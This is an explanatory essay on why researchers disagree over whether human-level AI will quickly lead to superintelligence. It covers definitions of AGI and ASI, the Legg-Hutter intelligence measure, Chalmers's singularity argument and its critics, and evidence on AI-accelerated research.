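# Will human-level AI lead to superintelligence? Why AI researchers disagree

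## What researchers disagree about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means one far more capable than humans across nearly all domains. Some AI researchers expect superintelligence to arrive within months or a few years of AGI. Others expect a gap of decades or a plateau near the human level, and some reject the concept of superintelligence itself.

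Neither definition specifies which humans or which tasks count, and researchers make different choices. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives usable definitions. The report, by researchers at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that build the most capable AI models, defines AGI as AI that performs like the median human on most cognitive tasks. It defines ASI as AI that beats large, well-coordinated groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. A system with a single superhuman skill, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is therefore not an ASI. The first AGI would be superhuman at many things from the start, because current models already outdo people in many respects but aren't general enough to count as AGI.

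Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which helps to build still better AI. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human involved. Genewein and colleagues also count partial versions, such as AI systems that write or select training data for the next model, and they think this plausibly happens already. An intelligence explosion is the rapid, accelerating rise in capability that such a loop might produce. Takeoff speed is how long it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and a "fast takeoff" would take months or perhaps a few years.

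### Four separate claims

The claim that AGI will soon lead to superintelligence combines four predictions: that superintelligence is possible, that it would follow from AGI without a further conceptual breakthrough, that the transition would be fast, and that AI doing AI research would drive it. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates a similar set of predictions and observes that each combines a claim about direction with claims about speed and scale. He thinks the best sceptical arguments challenge the claims about speed and scale but don't refute the ones about direction.

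Researchers disagree least about whether superintelligence is possible at all. Genewein and colleagues give the usual reasons. Engineers can copy a computer program exactly, including its memories, run it faster on better hardware, and pass what one copy has learned to all the others. Nobody can do this with a brain. They conclude that AI is unlikely to stall near the human level, at least if one counts whole collectives of AI systems. Someone could consistently accept that AI could amount to a million tireless copies of an average person, yet doubt that it could become a single mind that no person can follow.

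Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, are prominent dissenters. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as a separate species or a potentially superintelligent entity. They are criticizing a way of thinking about AI more than trying to prove that a superintelligent machine cannot exist.

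Whether AGI would need another big idea to become ASI is a harder question, partly because people disagree about when the new idea would be needed. Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta and now chairs a start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, thinks it is needed before AGI. He told an audience in April 2026 that machines need a new approach to reach human-like intelligence, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He does not believe that scaling up large language models, the text-trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT, will lead to AGI or to superintelligence, according to Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) quotes his answer on when superintelligence might come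 as "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime. These statements don't address whether AGI, once built, would need a further idea to become ASI. If somebody finds the new approach and builds AGI with it, the same approach might or might not lead to superintelligence.

Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's training methods are not enough to reach AGI. They distinguish extensions of those methods, such as models that keep learning after release, from paradigm shifts, such as a new architecture. But they describe a route beyond AGI that might need no new idea, which is to run millions or billions of human-level systems, each far faster than today's hardware allows. They think it is hard to argue that this would not amount to ASI.

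Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In a podcast debate with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published in November (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Kokotajlo said he expects the limitations of current systems, such as the amount of data they need to learn, to disappear fairly quickly once automated research speeds up progress. On this view, the breakthroughs may still be necessary, but humans need not make them. His confidence that nothing will block the way from AGI to ASI therefore depends on AI doing AI research, and someone who doubts that automated research will speed up progress has little reason to share his confidence.

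Even if more of the same is enough to reach superintelligence, it won't necessarily happen quickly, because "more" could mean increasing chips, money and electricity by many orders of magnitude. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it) grows about tenfold a year. Each year, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, investment by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3, which multiplies to 11.25, and they round down. Ten years at that rate would increase effective compute by a factor of ten billion. This calculation doesn't require AI to do any research, so AI could conceivably go from human level to superintelligence fairly quickly without an intelligence explosion. But Genewein and colleagues leave open how much capability the compute would yield, and say capability might grow linearly,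 exponentially or anything in between.

At the slow end, Kapoor argued that AI's impact will take decades, not months, in a debate dkalish reports in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*. Even so, a very capable system could appear quickly and spread slowly, and the two sides do not always notice whether they are arguing about when such a system will appear or how fast it will spread.

The case for a *very* fast passage rests mostly on the claim about AI research. Erdil described the strong form of this claim in the debate that Patel hosted. In this version, the stock of computing power and real-world data stays roughly fixed, and better AI systems use it more efficiently to find still better systems. The loop runs through many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out, producing perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years and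 thinks Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. One can also accept the loop and doubt the explosion. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, says in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that AI is slowly becoming the main means of improving AI, but adds that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint. Genewein and colleagues treat recursive improvement as one of four routes to ASI, alongside scaling, new paradigms and large collectives of AI agents.

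The table shows where six people or groups stand on the four claims. A dash means only that the source in the last column does not give their view on that claim.

| Who | Possible? | No further breakthrough? | Fast? | AI research as the engine? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes, by implication | Yes | Yes | Patel |
| Ege Erdil | Yes | – | Probably not by 2029 | Doubts the strong form | Patel |
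| Genewein and colleagues | Yes | Open | Open | One route of four | Genewein and colleagues |
| Yann LeCun | Not ruled out | Not by scaling language models | – | – | Semafor; MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East |
| Jon Crowcroft | – | – | Sees no evidence of it | Accepts the loop, not the explosion | Live Science |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Reject the framework | – | No: impact over decades | – | dkalish |

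The frequent dashes are part of the problem. People usually argue for the claim they care about and leave listeners to guess at the rest.

### From speculation to company aim

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and he coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" for the result. He thought somebody would more likely than not build such a machine in the twentieth century. For decades, the idea was discussed mostly by a few mathematicians, roboticists and novelists. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff discussed the mathematics of a runaway loop in 1985. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for the point at which people can no longer predict what happens, and wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or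 after 2030. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* followed in 2005, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. None of these writers could examine a system anywhere near the human level.

Over the last decade, Genewein and colleagues write, human-level AGI went from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations. Some now aim beyond it. Meta has a head of superintelligence, and LeCun says that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI says that it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of eleven weeks inside Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range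 of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounts for some 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So a weak form of the loop, in which AI helps people improve AI, already runs in at least one company, but the strong form, with no humans in it, is still a forecast. Some company heads have called for a slower pace, and two have said that the singularity may already have begun.

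### Why the date of AGI is a different question

People who predict the same year for AGI can differ by decades on when superintelligence will follow. The gap between the two varies from forecast to forecast. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, sixteen years later. The roboticist Hans Moravec, writing in 1998, expected human-level AI by 2040 and intelligence far beyond it by 2050. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will become fully automated in 2027 and, according to Patel, expects superintelligence in the same year.

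People who give an early date for AGI do not necessarily expect much from it. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, says that AGI has already arrived. His example, in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, is an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he puts the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks AGI is still a couple of years off because his definition is more demanding. He means a system that can handle almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

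Some people who expect AGI do not expect ASI. In *The Three AI Pills*, the blogger thezvi describes one group who think AI will do most digital work but expect daily life to look much as it does now, and another who think AI will outdo people at nearly everything within their lifetimes. He places himself and the leading AI companies in the second group, which expects superintelligence.

When AGI will arrive and how quickly superintelligence will follow are related questions, though. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, and he attributes his disagreement with Kokotajlo mainly to how strongly each believes in the software loop. If partly automated research already speeds up progress, AGI will come sooner, so someone who believes in the loop has reason to expect both an early date and a fast takeoff. People can then mistake evidence that AGI is close for evidence that superintelligence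 will follow quickly, when it may bear only on the date.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Defining terms helps people notice when they are answering different questions, but it can't settle what machines will do. Laying out an argument makes clear what follows from the premises and which premise a sceptic has to deny. But the decisive premises tend to be quantities, such as how fast research gets harder or how much experiments depend on computing power, and nobody can determine these by reasoning.

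Researchers use growth models to quantify those premises. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that in some economic models, automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months. Such models can show which assumption the answer depends on, but Genewein and colleagues point out that recursive improvement has no historical precedent, so researchers have no data to fit a forecast to.

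Measurements are the most factual evidence available, but they describe only systems that exist now. At Anthropic, METR drew on the company's own benchmark index. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful, according to Infobae. METR's own measure, the length of task that an AI system can complete, has become very noisy for the most capable systems. Understanding AI gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model. Even a precise figure would have to be extrapolated to estimate progress from AGI to ASI.

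Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are of limited help. In informal polls, Anthropic staff rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model, while the company's measured progress roughly doubled. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, had already judged a staff survey to be weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

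Large surveys of AI researchers show how opinion divides and whether it changes, but not whether the majority is right. Respondents may be experts at building models but not at forecasting their progress. Forecasting panels include people whose past predictions have been scored, but only on questions that have already resolved. In a 2022 tournament that Williams cites, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July 2025. Nobody has a record of forecasting the transition from AGI to ASI. Paired debates, such as the one between Erdil and Kokotajlo, are good for finding exactly where two informed people disagree, but they show little about how many others disagree on the same point.

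Interviews and public statements show what people are willing to say on the record. Crowcroft dismisses company heads' talk of a singularity as an effort to sustain hype, and they do have products and shares to sell. But they also see unreleased models and internal results, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a bold statement reflects better information or a stronger motive to make it.

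## How definitions of AGI and superintelligence change the answer

Two researchers can expect the same machines in the same years and still disagree about whether superintelligence will quickly follow AGI, because they define the two terms differently. A researcher who sets a low bar for AGI and a high one for superintelligence will see a long gap between them, while one who does the opposite will see almost no gap.

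### Where people set the bars

The best-known definition of superintelligence, from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), is any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom doesn't put a number on "greatly". He allows for a superintelligence that thinks better than people do, one that thinks as they do but much faster, and one made up of a great many lesser minds that work well together. If the last two count, speed and copying could turn a human-level system into a superintelligence without improving the quality of its thinking.

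Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed a scale of "Levels of AGI" instead of a single threshold. They count only non-physical tasks, so an AGI doesn't need a body. It doesn't need to be conscious either, but it must be able to learn new skills. They also placed other people's definitions of AGI on the scale.

| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Whose AGI belongs here |
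|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | The computer scientists Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who held that the language models of 2023 were already AGI |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and several others |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | – |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | OpenAI |
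| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | Nobody's: Morris and colleagues call this level artificial superintelligence |

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that act largely on their own and outperform people at most economically valuable work. That is one level below superintelligence, whereas Genewein and colleagues put AGI at level 2, which is three levels below. So a researcher at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind who seem to forecast the same transition may be forecasting quite different amounts of progress. But the levels only rank systems against people. They don't measure how much research lies between the 50th percentile and the 99th, or between the best human and something better.

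Morris and colleagues take their percentiles from adults who have the skill in question, so they would compare a system's English prose only with that of fluent, literate people. Taken literally, the "median human" of the DeepMind report is a much lower bar, because the median human can't write a computer program or read Portuguese. But the report refers to level 2, so it presumably means skilled adults as well. Each level requires a given performance only on "most" tasks, so a system can qualify while being brilliant at some things and poor at others. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme makes generality a yes-or-no matter. They propose five levels of generality as well, and an agent at the highest level can do the full range of human cognitive tasks.

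Uneven abilities already make progress hard to measure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a framework that compares AI systems with a well-educated adult across the core domains of cognition. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5, a 2025 model, scores 57%, with serious deficits in long-term memory. Two systems could both score 57% but share almost no weaknesses. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by researchers at Google, classifies the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match, as a basis for better measurements.

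*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also lists some rival definitions. Expert surveys often use "high-level machine intelligence", which in one version means systems that do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A far stricter definition, "Top human-Expert Dominating AI" (TED-AI), requires a system to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and adapting to new situations.

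Genewein and colleagues set an unusually high bar for superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. That is at least a hundred thousand years of expert work in about one year. The 2010 cut-off keeps the bar fixed, since people become more capable as their tools improve. Without it, a human team could in theory always match a superintelligence by building one and using it.

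They considered but decided against a still higher bar, at which adding a large group of humans to the system would make virtually no difference to its results. They also concede that a system that performs only at expert level, but across a broad range of tasks, would arguably be a form of superintelligence, since no person is an expert in everything.

People also raise the standard for AGI as models improve. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, says he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. He now thinks they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, as Fortune reported. If researchers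 refuse to call a system AGI until it has no weaknesses left, the first one they agree on will be far above human level at nearly everything else. The step from AGI to superintelligence will then look short, mostly because they applied the term AGI so late.

### A measure without humans in it

Percentiles run out at the best human, so they are of little use for describing what lies above. For that, Genewein and colleagues turn to a measure by Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, both of whom are among the report's authors. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

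$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent: a person, a program or anything else that takes in observations and rewards and chooses its next action. Each μ is an environment, which responds to every action with a new observation and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head.

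E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a very short description, while a long random string usually has none much shorter than itself. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum of V over all environments in E, and each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

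The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial that also fits gives 58. Legg and Hutter want agents to benefit, on average, from choosing the simple pattern.

To see the effect of the weights, suppose there are only two environments, one with a 3-bit description and the other with a 10-bit description, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that gets full reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.001. A generalist that gets half the reward in each scores about 0.063, more than sixty times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

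The formula doesn't refer to people, and it puts every agent on one continuous scale. In Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent that acts at random scores near the bottom, one that remembers more of its past generally scores higher, and one that also plans ahead scores higher still. At the top is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, weighs each by its simplicity and the evidence so far, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. Human intelligence is somewhere in between, at a point with no special mathematical significance. Genewein and colleagues therefore describe AGI and superintelligence only roughly, as long as the two are well apart on the scale. They add that AIXI is a learner, so it should be compared with a method for training AI rather than with a finished model.

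A continuum shows that there is room above the human level, but not how hard it is to get there. A small difference in Υ can also be a large difference in practice, because an environment whose description is 100 bits longer counts about 10³⁰ times less. Running a research institute takes many more bits to describe than tossing coins, so two agents could have almost the same score even if only one of them could run the institute.

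Nobody can calculate Υ either. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those never finish running, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which. A programmer who finds a short description knows that K is at most that long, but can't in general show that nothing shorter exists. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that this makes it difficult to build a practical test. AIXI is incomputable too. Programmers can write algorithms that approximate it and improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues point out that the brute-force versions need very rapid growth in computing power for linear gains in intelligence. So the theory is compatible with further gains in intelligence being either hard or easy.

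Researchers also disagree about the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights. Different weights could rank agents differently. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge a related criticism, that an average over all computable worlds may not be what matters for systems that must be useful in ours. The measure could count only tasks of current and future human interest, but somebody would have to decide which those are, making it less independent of human judgement.

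### One system, three verdicts

Suppose a company builds a system, M, and tests it on a hundred kinds of cognitive task. A single copy beats every living person at 60 of them, including programming and mathematics, and equals the best professionals at another 35, including learning new skills. It is no better than an ordinary skilled adult at the last five, which include choosing research problems that will still look worthwhile in ten years and holding a large team together. The company can run as many copies as it likes, at whatever speed it can pay for, but they all have the same strengths and weaknesses.

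If AGI is defined as TED-AI and superintelligence as level 5 of Morris and colleagues, there is no gap between the two for M. M matches or exceeds the best professionals at 95 of 100 tasks, which is surely "virtually all", so it is an AGI. It beats everyone at 60, which is "most", so it is also a superintelligence. On a stricter reading of TED-AI, which required matching the best humans at all 100 tasks, M would be a superintelligence but not yet an AGI.

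If we keep TED-AI but replace level 5 with Bostrom's definition, M falls short because it only equals the best people at 35 tasks, rather than greatly exceeding them. But the company could run M a hundred times as fast as a person works, so each copy would do more than eight years' work a month at the standard of the best professionals. That is enough for someone who counts speed, as Bostrom does, so the gap is small and the company can close it with chips and electricity.

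Finally, if both definitions come from Genewein and colleagues, M became an AGI long ago, when an earlier version reached ordinary competence at 51 of the tasks, but it still isn't a superintelligence. A million fast copies would beat tens of thousands of experts in any contest where the copies could work separately and check their own results. They wouldn't have the same advantage in a ten-year research programme, which depends throughout on choosing the right problems and keeping the team together. Every copy is ordinary at both, while the experts include some of the best people in the world at each. The gap between AGI and superintelligence is large partly because the threshold for AGI is lower under these definitions, and partly because the one for superintelligence is higher.

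This last verdict is disputable. Someone who agrees with Genewein and colleagues that enough human-level systems would amount to a superintelligence will expect M's copies to find a way around their weak points, perhaps by pursuing a thousand research problems at once and seeing which ones yield results. Changing the definitions can't settle whether that would work, because it depends on what the machines can do.

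### Objections to the scale itself

Yann LeCun rejects the idea of general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he and Hassabis argued about it in public in December 2025. LeCun said on a podcast that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general. He gave the example of chess, which people are bad at because their brains lack the memory to search through a large tree of possible moves. Computers have been able to do calculus for decades, but robots still can't do what any cat can.

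Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he said a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both brains and AI foundation models as approximate versions of a Turing machine, an idealised all-purpose computer. He also used the chess example to support his own view, saying it was amazing that people, who evolved to hunt and gather, could invent chess at all, let alone science and the 747.

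LeCun and three co-authors replied two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny that people have either kind of intelligence. They argue that even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, its memory, time and attention are finite, and it can deal with only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

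LeCun's side has the better argument about Turing machines. An old desktop computer with enough memory is also a Turing machine, and nobody calls it generally intelligent. People stand out for how much they learn from limited data in a limited time. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is harder to dismiss, because the ability to invent games, sciences and aircraft is broad in practice, whatever one calls it.

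The more ambitious argument, from Goldfeder and colleagues, is that humans and machines can do different, partly overlapping sets of tasks, so their abilities don't fall on a single scale. They base this partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning algorithm is best for every problem. They add that a system with finite energy has less energy for each task as it takes on more of them, and that skills learned together can interfere with one another. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, made its big gains by concentrating on one scientific problem. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore see no reason to expect the most capable AI systems to have the human mix of abilities, or to treat human performance as the natural reference point.

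The theorem is weaker support than it seems, because it holds when all possible problems count equally. The Legg-Hutter measure gives more weight to simple patterns, and under that weighting AIXI is the best agent overall. How much the theorem matters for real machines therefore depends on whether the problems people care about share structure. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure.

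Even if they are right that there is no single scale of intelligence, a machine that is better than people at everything they do is more intelligent than people, however the skills are weighted. Comparisons have no clear answer when each system is better at something. If one is better at chess and another at negotiation, which is more intelligent depends on how much each skill counts. Bostrom, like Genewein and colleagues, defines superintelligence roughly as superiority in virtually all domains, so neither definition needs a single scale. The chess example even supports their case, since it shows how far a machine can surpass the best human.

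LeCun does not seem to deny that such machines are possible. Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues want the field to aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can adapt to outperform humans at any task they can do, and can also take on useful tasks they can't. Most people would call that a superintelligence. The main difference is that it may have to learn a task before it excels at it. An undated forum post, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, quotes LeCun as acknowledging that machines will eventually surpass people in all domains where people are intelligent.

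The case for specialists doesn't rule out superintelligence either. Goldfeder and colleagues suggest building the strongest possible specialists and combining them where necessary. Genewein and colleagues would count a collective of millions of instances as a superintelligence. A well-organised collection of specialists could fit both views.

The objection does more damage to forecasts that extend a model's scores on some index past the human mark and conclude that superintelligence will come soon afterwards. If abilities are largely separate, passing the human mark on one of them is poor evidence about the others, and the last ones to arrive may need methods of their own. Someone who agrees with LeCun therefore has good reason to expect slower, more uneven progress towards superintelligence. But Goldfeder and colleagues still propose to measure adaptable intelligence on a single scale, the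 speed at which a system acquires new skills, which could be used to rank people and machines. They also leave open which tasks are useful enough to count.

### What fixed definitions leave open

If everyone adopted the definitions of Genewein and colleagues, many disagreements would end. Jensen Huang could still say that an agent able to build a briefly popular app already exists without contradicting anyone who thinks AGI is years away, and LeCun could drop the word "general" while keeping nearly all his opinions.

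Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil would still disagree about how likely AI systems are to improve one another so fast that years of progress happen in months, whatever definitions of AGI and superintelligence they used.

Researchers would also still disagree about M's five weak skills. Goldfeder and colleagues note that systems can surpass people without imitating them, by practising against themselves or searching through large numbers of simulated attempts, provided that the objective is well defined. That condition holds for chess but not for choosing a research problem that will matter in ten years, where results also come in slowly. Researchers who expect superintelligence to follow quickly have to believe either that AI systems will learn such skills anyway or that enough copies can manage without them.

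Time is a separate difficulty, because Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to finish in perhaps a tenth of the time experts take, yet they list the pace of the physical world among its fundamental limits. If nobody can simulate an experiment accurately, someone has to run it and wait for the result. If a problem depends on a series of such experiments, a system could be far better than any team of experts at designing and interpreting them and still not finish much sooner.

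## Arguments for and against superintelligence following AGI

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gives the classic argument that machines will far surpass human intelligence. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at every such activity could also design better machines than they can. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, finds a hint of the idea in a 1951 text by Alan Turing, who expected thinking machines to overtake people soon after their invention, but Good explained how this could happen.

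Good's argument starts from a machine that is already far better than everyone at everything, which most people would call a superintelligence. He gives no reason to think that a human-level machine would lead to one. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good also leaves the reader to assume that the process repeats.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers filled both gaps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, writes "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His AI corresponds roughly to AGI and his AI++ to superintelligence. The argument runs:

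1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to every line. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to. Anyone who takes AGI for granted has accepted line 1, so the remaining question is whether lines 2 and 3 are true.

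Chalmers supports line 2 with the idea of an extendible method, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, at least without genetic engineering. Copying a brain neuron by neuron isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Anyone who denies line 2 would have to believe that people are about as intelligent as anything can easily become, or that they can create intelligence up to exactly the human level and no further. Chalmers finds neither very plausible. But today's models learn mostly from what people have written, which is a less arbitrary reason to suspect a ceiling near the human level.

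Line 3 is Good's argument with the repetition made explicit. If people build an AI+ that is more intelligent than they are by some margin, and it is a correspondingly better designer, it can build a successor that exceeds it by the same margin, and so on until there is an AI++. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, capability never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

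Chalmers defends the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He suggests that they differed relatively little in their ability to design things, yet Turing produced the computer and the average person produced nothing of importance. This is thin evidence, because it is one comparison within the human range and line 3 requires the thesis to hold for many generations above that range. Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument.

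### Which premise the critics deny

Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his first paper in a second, also called *The Singularity*. By his count, about four endorsed the claim that an intelligence explosion is likely, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it. The table shows which commentators he answered on each point. One commentator, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013), raised several objections and considers the most serious to be that human life may end long before any explosion.

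| Critic | What they deny | Their reason | Chalmers's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selmer Bringsjord | Line 1, and the route to AI++ | People are beyond ordinary computation, and ordinary computers can't create anything that is | Mice and Einstein could both fall within ordinary computation, with plenty of room above Einstein |
| Arkady Plotnitsky | Line 1 | Brains and evolution may be too complex to reproduce | Centuries should be long enough |
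| Igor Aleksander | Line 1, and the step to AI+ | AI is far off, and its designers would need complete knowledge of themselves | Machine learning can take a different route from human intelligence |
| Susan Greenfield, Francis Heylighen, Chris Nunn | No particular line | AI would lack understanding, a body or a culture | Designers can build these in |
| Drew McDermott | Line 3 | The gains may shrink towards a limit | The argument defines each step as having a minimum size |
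| Robin Hanson | None | Rising IQ scores and cultural development would lead to AI++ anyway | Three IQ points a decade comes to 90 in 300 years |
| Prinz | "Absent defeaters" | People may destroy themselves first | The conclusion only covers cases without such a disaster |

Chalmers's reply to McDermott is logically correct but doesn't answer McDermott's worry. Chalmers can define a step as having a minimum size, but then someone has to show that systems will remain able to take such steps, which is the proportionality thesis again. Chalmers acknowledges this, and thinks the prospects for a full explosion may depend largely on the thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on it.

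A teacher in the audience at Berkeley suggested a useful test of Good's argument. If we trained a superteacher who surpassed every existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better teachers, since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, and the result would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this, because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the brain's capacity sets a limit in any case. Believers in the intelligence explosion can reply that machine design is different because designers can change the machine's capacity. That may well be true, but it is a separate claim about machines that doesn't follow from Good's three sentences.

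Yann LeCun and others who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity can still accept a version of the argument. Chalmers replaces intelligence with any ability, such as programming, that helps a system create systems with more of that ability. If programming ability grows explosively, other abilities will grow with it only to the extent that they correlate with it, and he expects a stronger correlation for scientific ability than for happiness. AI systems could therefore become extraordinarily good at writing AI software while improving much less at running a company. Chalmers answers that a brilliant designer doesn't need an ability itself if it can design another system that has it.

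### Many copies of one good mind

Superintelligence might also follow AGI without any machine designing a better one. Suppose AI stops improving once a system matches an ordinary skilled adult. Its owners can still run large numbers of fast copies. They can put one copy through many lifetimes of simulated experience to make it a specialist, then run as many copies of that specialist as they need.

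Genewein and colleagues list several other advantages that grow with computing power. Today's language models can take in several books in seconds, and their working memory could become far larger than a person's. Copies of the same model can pool what they learn by averaging the updates that result from each copy's experience. An AI chief executive could talk to more or less every employee. No human can do this in a large organisation, which is partly why such organisations need layers of managers.

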